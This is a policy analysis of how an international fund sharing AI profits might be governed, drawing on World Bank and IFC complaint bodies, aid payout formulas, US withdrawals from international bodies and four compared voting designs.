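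1. Two or more people in the borrowing country write to the three-member Panel. They must say that the Bank broke its own policies, that this has seriously harmed them or probably will, and that they have already complained to its managers.
2. The managers have 21 working days to reply, and the Panel has another 21 to recommend for or against an investigation.
3. The Bank's board authorises the investigation. If the Panel recommends one and the complaint meets the technical conditions, the board is supposed to agree without judging the merits.
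4. The complainants and the borrowing government can choose mediation. If they sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case and makes no finding.
5. Otherwise the Panel investigates and reports on whether the Bank followed its policies.
6. Managers write a plan to deal with any breach, and the board decides whether to approve it.

The Panel can't order compensation, stop a project or recommend a remedy, and it needs the borrowing government's consent to visit. Its power is to embarrass managers in front of their own board. The World Bank task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which reviews the Bank's complaint bodies, finds numerous cases in which managers acted after the Panel had found a breach. But in Bolivia, where the Panel blamed managers' failures for harm around a road project, the communities say they have had no redress, according to the Bank Information Center's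 *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*.

Few people use the Panel. It has received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Borrowers don't have to tell anyone it exists, and many people living near a project don't know the Bank is paying for it. The Panel and the mediation service together cost about $10 million a year, or roughly $1 for every $8,000 of projects the Bank approves.

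An AI fund would need a broader test of harm than the Panel's, which compares people's situation with what it would have been without the project and doesn't count disappointed expectations. Under that test, villagers could complain if a data centre dried up their well, but not if a minister stole the money for their promised clinic, because they would be no worse off than if the fund had never promised it. The most common harm from a body that shares out money would probably be money that didn't arrive, so the fund's complaints office would need the power to investigate missing payments.

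### When the board overrules its own watchdog

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, has a separate complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The CAO can open an investigation without the board's permission. It can recommend remedies, and it checks whether managers carry out their plans. In early 2026 it had 46 open cases, compared with 14 for the Panel and the mediation service combined.

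A case from Cambodia shows the limits of this independence. Borrowers complained in 2022 about six microfinance lenders that the IFC had financed. The IFC's managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023 by arguing that it fell outside the CAO's mandate, then withdrew the objection. In October 2025 the CAO sent the board a report concluding that the IFC had not followed its environmental and social policies and that this had harmed borrowers. Managers replied that those policies did not apply to microfinance.

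In June 2026 the board sided with the managers. The IFC (2026) statement says there was no breach of policy and announces a special plan to help the 18 complainants, for example by restructuring their loans. The head of the CAO resigned the next day. The board then barred the office from taking new microfinance complaints and told it to suspend 11 existing cases, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

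The IFC's argument about scope has some merit, since rules written with dams and factories in mind may fit small loans badly, and the board promised to consider borrower protection when it next revises them. But the side that had lost the investigation decided what the rules covered, more than four years after the complaint. Anyone considering a complaint about another kind of project now has reason to wonder whether the board will decide the rules don't cover that either.

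Earlier the same month, the Bank's boards had agreed to merge the Panel, the mediation service and the CAO. The World Bank (2026) says the merged body will be independent of managers and report directly to the boards. Critics at the Bretton Woods Project object that the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the policy that will govern it. Reporting to the board would protect investigators from managers, but in the Cambodian case the board itself rejected the finding.

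An AI fund could let its complaints body decide which cases fall within its mandate, as courts usually do. If the board divided its seats between contributors and recipients, the charter could also let the board reject a finding only if a majority of each group agreed and the board published its reasons. Neither group could then suppress a report alone. They could still do so together, and might want to if a recipient government had stolen the money and a contributor's company had supplied the project.

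### Courts and legal immunity

People who fail with a complaints office may try a court, but international bodies generally have immunity from lawsuits. The leading American case concerned a coal-fired power station at Mundra, in western India, for which the IFC had lent $450 million. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had damaged their fishing grounds and water. The CAO found in 2013 that the IFC had not met its own standards. The villagers thought the IFC's response was inadequate and sued it in Washington in 2015.

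The case, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, depended on a 1945 law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts, but Congress has since let people sue them over commercial activities. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that international organisations' immunity had narrowed too.

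The villagers still lost. Lower courts held that their complaint was really about conduct in India, which fell outside the exception for commercial activity in the United States, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The earlier ruling therefore made some lawsuits possible, but it did not show that people harmed by a foreign project can get their claims heard.

The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's charter can grant it wider immunity, so the founders of an AI fund would have to decide how much to give it. Recipients might want wide immunity, since a judge in an AI-leading state could otherwise freeze the fund's assets, but people whom the fund harmed would want less. Most international bodies defend their immunity by pointing to their internal complaints offices, and the World Bank's task force counts support for immunity among the benefits of those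 offices. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an article by two campaigners, argues that the claim to immunity would not be legitimate without independent complaints bodies. On that reasoning, a fund whose board could overrule its complaints office should have less immunity. Binding arbitration might suit both recipients and people harmed by the fund better than full immunity or national courts.

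### Auditors and the Global Fund's lost money

The Global Fund's inspector general looks for misuse of money, reports to the board and publishes the results. The fund then asks the recipient to repay. If a country doesn't, the fund can cut that country's next allocation by up to twice the sum owed.

In January 2011 the Associated Press reported on the inspector general's findings from a handful of African countries. In one AIDS programme in Mauritania, 67 per cent of the spending was suspect, as was 36 per cent in a tuberculosis and malaria programme in Mali. The sums investigators had identified came to $34 million, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $13 billion the fund had paid out by then. They had examined only a small part of the spending, so nobody knew the true rate.

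The fund had already published most of this, but Germany still suspended its €200 million contribution for the year, about eight times the missing money, and Sweden also held back funds. An outside panel then recommended tighter financial controls. In November 2011 the fund cancelled its next round of grants for lack of money, though the financial crisis was also squeezing donors' budgets. Its executive director announced his resignation two months later. The board dismissed the inspector general in late 2012, citing his performance.

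The penalty did get donors a better-run fund, but it fell mostly on patients, few of whom lived in the countries where the theft had happened. It also gave other funds a reason to investigate less thoroughly or publish less. Donors that want honest audits would do better to agree beforehand on how they will respond when an audit finds problems. They could, for example, promise to keep paying as long as the fund recovers any missing money and fixes the weakness within a year.

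Contractors can face a more precise penalty. The World Bank excludes firms and individuals from its projects for fraud or corruption, after an investigation, a first ruling and, if they contest it, a fresh hearing before a separate board. In fiscal 2025 its compliance office dealt with 101 sanctioned parties and released 18 from sanctions, according to Mondaq's *The World Bank Group*. This punishes the contractor without harming patients, but it can't be used against a finance minister.

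### Rules for public investment funds

A body that owned AI shares would also have to account for how it invested. The nearest thing to an international standard is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary rules that the owners of sovereign wealth funds agreed in 2008, after Western governments worried that state funds from the Gulf and Asia were buying companies for political reasons. Under the principles, funds should publish their purpose and governance, keep daily management separate from their owners, and invest on financial grounds unless they openly declare other aims. An AI fund that used its votes to promote safety could comply by saying so in its published policy.

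The members mostly assess themselves, and nobody can fine or expel a government for investing badly at home, so the principles work through reputation. Reputation may matter to a fund that wants to buy foreign companies without alarming their governments, but it gives little protection to the citizens who own the money.

Norway's oil fund, worth around $2 trillion, has much stronger controls, and most of them are national. Parliament approves the broad rules, the finance ministry writes the mandate, and a branch of the central bank invests the money. The fund may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. It publishes every holding and announces its votes five days before a shareholder meeting. Governments are meant to spend only about 3 per cent of its value a year on average, though they can spend more in a crisis.

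The fund also has an ethics council, which can recommend selling companies involved in serious harm. In November 2025 parliament suspended this system while a commission reviewed it. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell several of the biggest American technology companies, which had come under scrutiny for their work for Israel. Parliament relaxed the rules of one of the world's most transparent funds when applying them might have meant giving up a large part of its technology holdings, and an AI fund would hold little besides technology.

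In Norway, voters could at least see what parliament had done and vote against it. An international fund could copy Norway's ownership limit, published votes and spending rule, but it has no electorate to hold it to account.

### Formulas, and who writes them

Audits and complaints come after the money has been spent. A payout formula limits the board beforehand, so there is less to gain from capturing the board, although it still chooses investments and contractors. How the money is shared then depends on what the formula counts.

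In August 2021 the IMF issued $650 billion of special drawing rights, which governments can exchange for hard currency, to help members through the pandemic. The IMF's charter requires it to distribute them in proportion to members' quotas, so nobody could accuse its managers of favouritism. Low-income countries got about $21 billion, or 3 per cent. The table compares these amounts with an equal payment per person, based on 2025 population shares.

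| Country | What it got, by quota | What it would have got per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $113 billion | $27 billion |
| China | $42 billion | $112 billion |
| India | $18 billion | $116 billion |

Rich countries later promised to pass on $100 billion, mostly as loans, which brought back the discretion that the formula had removed. Politics had also shaped the total, since the American share was close to the largest that the Treasury could approve without asking Congress. Changing the formula would require amending the charter, which the United States can block alone.

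IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, allocates money by a formula meant to reflect need and performance. In recent replenishments, a country's basic allocation has been proportional to its population and to the cube of its performance rating, and slightly lower for countries with higher income per head. Bank staff rate each country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6, and public administration counts for about two thirds of the performance rating.

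A country rated 4 therefore gets about 2.4 times as much per person as one rated 3 (4³ is 64 and 3³ is 27). A country with half the income per head of another gets only 9 per cent more, because the formula raises income to the power of −0.125. Need matters mostly in deciding who qualifies. Minimum grants, caps and special funding for countries in conflict soften these results. Donors and representatives of borrowers can renegotiate the formula every three years, which makes it easier to improve or distort than the IMF's. Governments also have a reason to lobby the staff who write the ratings, as they did over *Doing Business*.

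Equal payments per person leave much less to argue about. Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal annual dividend from its oil fund. The legislature first voted to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down. Recent dividends have mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. The state followed that law's formula for more than thirty years, until oil revenue collapsed and the governor halved the 2016 payment. The state's supreme court then ruled that the dividend had to compete with other spending in each year's budget. Legislators have argued over its size ever since.

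The Global Justice Fund would make its equal payments to governments instead of individuals. These "country dividends" would average 8.8 per cent of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa between 2026 and 2100, and 2.2 per cent in North America and Oceania, according to the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*. The Project wants strong conditions based on results, such as emissions, spending on schools and health, and the distribution of income, but would leave countries largely free to choose how to meet them.

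The conditions bring back the problem that the formula solves, since somebody has to decide whether a country has missed its target and how much to withhold. A friendly government might get another year to improve when an unfriendly one would not. If the founders wrote equal payments into the charter, members would find it harder to abandon them later, because the charter would be more difficult to amend than a budget.

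Even population figures can become political. Nigeria shares out federal money and seats partly by population, and its government threw out the results of the 1973 census after bitter disputes. A windfall payment of $488 billion would provide $60 a head, so a government that overstated its population by 10 million would gain $600 million a year. The fund would probably have to use the UN's estimates and let governments appeal them to independent statisticians.

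### When the money doesn't reach people

Strict controls also do harm. Suppose extra checks on a $1 billion health programme prevent $10 million of theft but delay all the spending by three months. Patients wait longer for treatment, though the checks look good in an audit report. Auditors also tend to demand repayment when receipts are missing, even if nobody stole anything. A small charity that might have to repay $200,000 from its own reserves may stop working in remote districts, where receipts are hardest to get. Random audits with heavy penalties for fraud would probably do less damage than checking every payment in advance.

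Formulas work poorly when something unforeseen happens. One based on last year's income would miss a country whose call centres had just lost their work to AI. The usual answer is a reserve that the board can distribute in emergencies. But 10 per cent of the $488 billion would be $49 billion, more than IDA approves in a year, so there would still be a strong incentive to seek control over how the reserve is spent.

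A formula also cannot stop officials from keeping the money once it reaches their government, and these losses can be much larger than the leakage into tax havens. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) studied a Ugandan programme that owed every primary school a fixed sum per pupil. Between 1991 and 1995 the schools received on average 13 per cent of the money, and most received nothing. Local officials and politicians took most of the rest. The government then began publishing the transfers in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were getting more than 80 per cent. Other reforms happened at the same time, so publication may not explain all of the improvement, but it cost very little.

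Paying people directly avoids the officials. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 by mobile phone to each of more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger and colleagues, 2022) found that recipients spent more, that neighbours who got nothing also gained, and that prices hardly rose. Each dollar sent added about $2.50 to the local economy. This is good evidence that cash helps poor households and that a large sum need not simply push up prices. But the study covered only one-off payments in one area of a country with an excellent mobile payment system.

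Direct payments can also be stolen. GiveDirectly disclosed in 2023 that some of its staff in eastern Congo had helped to steal about $900,000 from recipients. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, so a worldwide scheme would miss many of the poorest or pay some people twice. Households can't build a power grid with $60 each, which is one reason the Global Justice Project would pay governments.

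A fund could keep each country's share the same whatever its board thought of the government, and change only how the money is delivered. If independent auditors found large-scale theft, the fund would send the money to households or through other agencies until the government fixed the problem. A corrupt ruler would lose control of the money, but the population would still receive it. The board also couldn't win votes by threatening to cut a country's share. The ruler could still block the payments by closing the phone network or expelling the agencies. The fund could then hold the country's share in trust, though people who needed the money that year would go without.

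## Why states would join, stay or leave

A government that stops paying in can harm every recipient at once, while a ruler who blocks payments harms the people of one country. Whether a government stops depends largely on how well it would do outside the body, and a state that leads in AI would do well. Voting rules affect the choice because they determine how much worse membership could become after a state joins.

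### What a leading state weighs

Suppose an AI-leading state pays 10 into a fund each year and gets 2 back. Membership also secures cooperation that the state values at 9, such as other countries' promises to report AI accidents and to keep reckless developers off their territory. The state's net gain is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, so it joins.

Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the other members will change the rules against the state, ending the cooperation. The state can then expect 2 + 9(1 − *p*), and it stays only if this is at least 10, so *p* can be at most one in nine, or about 11 per cent. In general, the most risk a state will accept is its gain from membership divided by the value of the cooperation it could lose.

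Votes on spending protect the state's payout of 2, while a veto over rule changes protects the 9 it could lose if the rules changed. If the chance of that loss, *p*, were one in five, the state would expect a total of 9.2 and leave. A veto would reduce *p* to zero and raise the expected total to 11. To reach even 10 through spending votes, the state would have to raise its payout from 2 to 2.8, a 40 per cent increase taken from other members' shares. The veto takes no money from those members at first, but it may leave them with bad rules for decades, as the IMF's members have found.

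The example assumes that the state can't get the cooperation any other way. If separate deals with allies would bring it cooperation worth 2, staying out would be worth 12, and it would refuse to join even with a veto. Such deals are probably the biggest obstacle to American membership, since the United States already has many allies and can offer them chips and models.

The right to leave can also substitute for a veto. A state that could stop paying on the day the rules changed would risk almost nothing by joining. If it had to give a year's notice, it could lose in one bad year what it had gained in eight good ones.

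A longer commitment makes small annual risks matter more. Suppose the state binds itself for ten years, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the others permanently change the rules against it. On average, it would lose cooperation for about 10 per cent of the period, just within its limit. At 3 per cent a year, it would lose about 15 per cent, so it should refuse to sign.

### What a lagging state weighs

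A state that lags in AI weighs the payments it expects against the conditions attached to them. It might have to drop a tax on foreign AI services, open its accounts to auditors or ban unlicensed training of powerful models. It also has to consider the chance that the other members will cut its share, add conditions or run out of money.

A state often has to meet the conditions for payment before it receives any money, and some of the changes it makes are hard to undo. For example, a tax on foreign companies is hard to bring back once those companies and their government have got rid of it. If the payments then shrink, the state may stay anyway, because a small payment is better than none and it has already given up the tax. The other members know this, so they have less reason to fear that cutting its share will make it leave.

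Lagging states therefore need written protection more than leading states do, but have less power to insist on it. A veto over new conditions and cuts to the payout formula, held by recipients as a group, would help them most. Without one, a careful finance minister would ask for the first payments in advance, or agree only to conditions that the country could reverse.

### What happened when the United States left

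In 2025, the United States left the loss and damage fund, to which it had pledged only $17.5 million, and the Just Energy Transition Partnership, which helps coal-dependent countries switch to cleaner power, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration withdraws from two major global climate programs*. Its exit from the partnership cut the money promised to South Africa from $13.8 billion to about $12.8 billion. The administration also cancelled $4 billion of unpaid pledges to the Green Climate Fund.

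On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). The order bars the government from funding any of them, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that Americans had little to show for their money (Mexico Business News, *Trump Withdraws US From Landmark Climate Treaty, 65 Other Bodies*). The next day the administration left the Green Climate Fund and gave up its board seat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the fund's goals conflicted with affordable energy (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026).

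As the Green Climate Fund (2026) pointed out, only parties to the convention can sit on its board, so the United States would have lost its seat anyway by leaving the convention. An AI fund could copy this rule by giving seats only to states that had joined a treaty on AI safety. A state would then lose more by leaving the treaty, but a government that objected to the treaty would also take its money out of the fund.

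The Green Climate Fund had provided $19 billion by the time the United States left (Schonhardt, *US ditches world's biggest climate fund*, 2026). The United States had paid only $2 billion of the $6 billion it had pledged since 2014 and had already cancelled the rest, so its formal exit removed little money that anyone still expected. The fund went on to approve more than $3 billion of financing in 2026, its second record year in a row (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026).

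That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because approvals draw on money that governments pledged years earlier. The replenishment for 2028 to 2031 will be the better test. Solomon Islands made the first pledge on 12 November (Green Climate Fund, 2026), but a small island state can't replace a major donor, and Britain had already halved its current pledge.

The United States did more damage by leaving the WHO, where it had been the largest contributor. After the announcement in January 2025, the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 instead of the $5.3 billion first proposed. A 1948 American law requires a year's notice and full payment of dues before the country leaves. The government gave the notice but left in January 2026 owing about $260 million.

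The United States has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank, where it can block charter changes on its own. That veto may be one reason it has stayed, but those bodies also cost it little each year and lend to countries it cares about. It also had a board seat at the Green Climate Fund and had used an effective veto there, but it still left because a new administration rejected the fund's purpose.

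### Pledges, treaty payments and endowments

How much a fund loses when a state leaves depends on where its money comes from. Suppose a fund spends $10 billion a year and one state supplies 30 per cent of it. The table shows how much the fund could spend after that state left if nobody else paid more.

| Source of money | First year after exit | Sixth year after exit | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
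| Yearly pledges | $7 billion | $7 billion | Other donors leave too |
| Treaty payments, with five years' notice | $10 billion | $7 billion | The state refuses to pay during the notice period |
| Endowment of $200 billion earning 5 per cent | $10 billion | $10 billion | A government freezes or taxes the assets |

Yearly pledges also let donors influence a body without leaving it. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, notes that voluntary contributions supplied over 75 per cent of the WHO's budget, and that some observers thought it declared the coronavirus emergency late for fear of losing China's contributions. An AI body would face this problem constantly, because almost any decision that helped the United States or China would annoy the other. Curl therefore recommends that such a body be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions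 stopped.

Treaty payments are steadier, but nobody can force a powerful state to make them. The usual penalty is withholding a privilege, as the UN did when it suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023. Curl suggests that an AI body could cut off computing power or model evaluations. This might worry Lebanon but would hardly affect the United States. Linking each member's dues to what it gains, as the World Trade Organization does by basing them on trade, might do more to keep a leading state paying.

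Charging for services wouldn't make a large fund financially independent of its contributors. Curl estimates that compulsory safety audits of about 45 AI companies would bring in $10 million a year, while a body sharing AI's benefits would need $1 billion to $10 billion.

An endowment protects best against states leaving, but it is by far the hardest to raise. The state in the example would have to put in $60 billion at the start instead of $3 billion a year. It would also give up the power to stop paying, so it would want a veto or a very strict charter.

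Governments can also freeze assets held in their countries, as Western governments did with around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. An endowment of shares in American AI companies would depend on American law, so the United States could do more harm to it after leaving than an ordinary donor could. Spreading the assets across countries would help, but not much if most of the valuable companies were American.

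### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

The United States opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected centralised global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a UN scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre, a research body for developing countries. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can only write reports, so the United States objects even to bodies with little power. Also in February, the United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, a voluntary text on sharing AI's benefits that had 92 signatories by March.

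China has instead founded an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. It cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to 40 per cent on UN figures.

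According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the governing Council tries for consensus and, if that fails, decides by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, 25 would have to attend, and 17 votes could then carry a decision. (Magliveras says that 13 votes would be enough for the original 29 members, but two thirds of the required 20 is slightly more than 13, so it would take 14.) Votes are not weighted by money, so China would have the same vote as Lesotho and no veto.

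China risks little by accepting equal votes because WAICO has no claim on Chinese companies' profits. The Council will set annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may adjust them for a country's ability to pay. It can also accept gifts from companies. Members can leave on a year's notice but still owe their dues. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards, since most of them have limited technology of their own, which would give China influence that does not depend on votes.

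The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has wider membership and less power. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is designed not to negotiate, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups, reports calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

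Developing countries mostly ask for the means to build and govern AI themselves. The South Centre reports that speakers at the New Delhi summit wanted innovators from poor countries to help create AI and not just buy it. Kanni Wignaraja, a senior UN development official, has urged Pacific states to help shape the rules before others settle them. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for building AI skills.

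On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of these positions includes a claim on the profits of AI companies. The British plan may still matter to a future fund, because it calls for many states to cooperate in ways that a leading state might be willing to pay for.

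### Do AI-lagging states have any bargaining power?

American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, and more than 150 countries have no such centres, according to Camelli and de Mooij. A leading state might therefore seem to lose nothing by staying out and refusing to share anything.

But AI companies need customers. India was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, as Wiaterek and Snoeij point out, and a government can tax sales to its own residents without anyone else's permission. Such a tax can provoke retaliation. Canada planned to start collecting a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payment was due. Britain kept a similar 2 per cent tax through its trade deal with Washington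 that year, so retaliation isn't certain. Retaliating would be harder if many countries introduced a tax together.

Some poor countries control minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later set quotas, and the price more than doubled within a year. Congo can therefore influence the cobalt market, but it has little power over the makers of AI chips, because most cobalt goes into batteries and chip makers could easily pay more for the little they use. The chip industry depends more on Japan and the Netherlands, which supply machines that the most advanced factories need. Neither country leads in building AI models, but both are American allies, and as Curl notes, states with such a hold on the supply chain have little reason to hand control to an international body.

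Data gives most countries less leverage than their governments might hope. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a country can't take its share back. It can still charge for data that developers don't have, such as hospital records or recordings of rarely written languages, but only if it can stop them from getting similar data elsewhere.

Energy has been more useful, at least in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates has cheap power and a great deal of capital, and in 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington has since relaxed its limits on chip sales to the Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Military help may have mattered more than electricity in the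 Emirates' case, and few other countries could offer either on that scale.

Safety cooperation is probably the best thing lagging states have to offer, because a limit on dangerous AI works badly if developers can move to a country that ignores it. Forethought's plan rewards this cooperation by reserving a tenth of the equity for countries that don't train frontier models without permission. But a country with spare power and data centres could become a haven for developers much more easily than Tuvalu could. If payments depended on how much trouble a state could cause, states would have a reason to look troublesome. Paying every state that accepted the rules the same amount per person would avoid this, though the most likely havens might then hold out for more.

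So the claim is wrong about India, the Emirates and perhaps a couple of dozen other states, and close to right about Togo or Tuvalu acting alone. Small states would do best in a group that included a few strong ones. But the strong ones would be tempted to leave for deals of their own, and a leading state would have good reason to offer them. Rivalry between the United States and China might improve the terms of such deals, but Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that it also presses countries to choose one of the two as a supplier.

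### Funds without the United States or China

Some coalitions survive without the United States. The EU vowed to keep working with other nations on climate change after the United States withdrew from a key climate treaty, according to The New Arab's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening pullback*. WAICO went from proposal to signing in a year, and the United States has never been a member of the Seabed Authority. But the climate funds spend their members' money, while most AI profits go to companies in the two states that might stay out.

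A coalition could still tax AI sales in its own markets. The EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Canada and South Korea produce about a third of the world's output. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year there, a 3 per cent levy would raise $6 billion, twice what Guterres asked for. The coalition could waive the levy for companies whose home state paid into the fund, much as the EU's carbon border charge deducts any carbon price a producer has already paid abroad. The American government would then have to choose between paying into the fund and letting the coalition tax American companies.

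The closest precedent for a coalition on AI is the global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. It let members collect extra tax from a multinational whose profits elsewhere were taxed at less than 15 per cent. After Congress threatened a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies, the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exempt those companies. A coalition on AI would need to decide beforehand how to share the cost of retaliation, because the American government would probably aim tariffs at whichever member was most likely to give in.

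A coalition that included China but not the United States could draw on the profits of Chinese AI companies, if China agreed to share them. But it would probably have few rich members, and Magliveras doubts that the EU's states would ever join WAICO. A coalition that included the United States but not China would be richer, but would depend on a government that left 66 international bodies in one day. A coalition without either could operate on a few billion dollars a year from sales taxes and donations. It could pay for training, clinics and some computing power, but it would have no shares in the leading companies and no say in how they were run.

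## Four designs for an AI wealth body, tested on the same cases

Any coalition would have to settle its own voting rules. To compare four possible sets of rules, suppose each governs the same body, which all 193 UN members have joined. The body owns $100 billion of shares, mostly in AI companies, and earns 5 per cent a year on them. Members contribute another $5 billion a year, so it can spend $10 billion a year. The United States pays 30 per cent of the contributions, China 20 per cent, 41 other contributors 38 per cent between them, and 150 recipients the remaining 12 per cent. Members vote on what they owe under the same rule they use for changing the charter.

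### The four designs

In the contribution fund, votes match those percentages. Grants and budgets need more than half the votes, and rule changes need 85 per cent. Moving votes from one member to another counts as a rule change, as it does at the IMF. The United States or China can block a rule change alone, but the 150 recipients can't block one even if they all vote together.

In the two-group fund, ten board members represent contributors and ten represent recipients. Every decision, including a rule change, needs six votes from each group, so any five members of one group can stop it. The United States has one seat, and its vote counts the same as any other.

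The population fund applies the Global Justice Fund's budget rule to every decision, so each one needs the support of 55 per cent of states (107 of them) with 60 per cent of the world's people. The United States and China can't block a decision even together, but any 87 states can, however small, and so can any group of states with more than 40 per cent of the world's people.

The formula fund's charter requires it to pay every government the same amount per inhabitant, about $1.20 a year at the start. The charter limits each year's spending to that year's contributions plus 5 per cent of the capital. A board of investment professionals manages the shares and has no say over the payments. Contributors and recipients have ten representatives each, and changing the formula or replacing an investment board member requires the votes of six from each group.

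### Results

In the table, E marks results supported by evidence from a comparable body, and R marks results based on reasoning from the rules.

| Case | Contribution fund | Two-group fund | Population fund | Formula fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contributor wants money sent to its allies | Probably gets it (E) | Needs six recipients to agree (R) | Needs 106 other states (R) | Has no grants to vote on (E) |
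| Recipients vote to spend the capital | Contributors outvote them (R) | Contributors block it (R) | Passes if India agrees (R) | Contributors block it (R) |
| Largest contributor stops paying | It keeps its veto (R) | Another contributor takes its seat (E) | It keeps its vote (R) | Every payment falls by 15% (R) |
| Income grows a hundredfold in ten years | Leading states control a far larger prize (R) | Board can't approve grants fast enough (E) | Contributors probably leave (E) | Payments keep up, and so does theft (E) |
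| A lagging state becomes a leading one | Its votes lag for decades (E) | It stays in the wrong group (E) | Contributors come close to a veto (R) | It pays more but stays in the wrong group (R) |

To send money to its allies through the contribution fund, the United States needs just over half of the smaller contributors' votes. Many of those governments are its friends and could expect a similar favour later. The main evidence that this happens is that IMF and World Bank lending leans towards countries close to the G7. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Bank has decided to end its targets for climate projects and phase out IBRD lending to China, and that the US Treasury Secretary welcomed both decisions in October 2026. The decisions fit this pattern, but his welcoming them doesn't prove that American pressure produced them.

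In the two-group fund, the United States could offer the six recipients chips or aid from outside the fund in return for their support. Temporary members of the Security Council have received extra aid, which suggests that governments do this. Buying the support of a hundred states would cost more than buying that of six. In the formula fund, the United States could still reward its allies, but only with its own money. The IMF's 2021 issue of special drawing rights followed its formula exactly, though the formula favoured rich members from the start.

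Recipients might have a good reason to spend the capital, since a child who needs treatment now gains nothing from a larger fund in 2050. But spending $100 billion would give everyone in the world a single payment of about $12 and halve the fund's later income. In the population fund, rich democracies and China have about 34 per cent of the population, too few to stop the others. They could block the vote if India, with nearly 18 per cent, joined them, so the safety of contributors' capital would depend on India.

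If the United States stops paying, total spending falls from $10 billion to $8.5 billion under every design, but the designs differ in who controls the rest. In the contribution fund, the United States still has 30 per cent of the votes and can block the rule change that would take them away. No member with a veto has stopped paying the IMF or the World Bank, so nobody knows whether the others would accept this. In the two-group fund, the other contributors can give the American seat to another country, as contributors to the Loss and Damage fund did when Australia took it.

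To grow a hundredfold in ten years, the fund would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year. It would end up spending $1 trillion annually, more than 300 times what the Green Climate Fund's divided board approved in its record year of 2026. A board that argues for months over one project could not approve that much. The formula fund would only have to raise its payment to about $120 a person, but that is 12 per cent of GDP in a country that produces $1,000 a head, and the evidence on aid and oil money suggests that officials would take a good part of it. The evidence that contributors would leave the population fund is indirect. EU governments have never let a majority set their contributions, and the leading industrial states stayed out of the seabed system until its members changed the voting rules.

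Suppose the rising state is India. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, show what could happen to it in the contribution fund. India has fewer votes at the Bank than Britain or France, although its economy is larger than either of theirs. Argentina holds more shares than Indonesia, whose economy is almost three times the size. Fixed groups also go out of date. The Bank's list of "developing and transition countries", unrevised since 2008, still includes South Korea and Singapore. In the population fund, India keeps its votes but changes its mind about the levy. Together with the United States and China, it would have 39 per cent of the population, and adding any ally the size of Germany would give them a veto.

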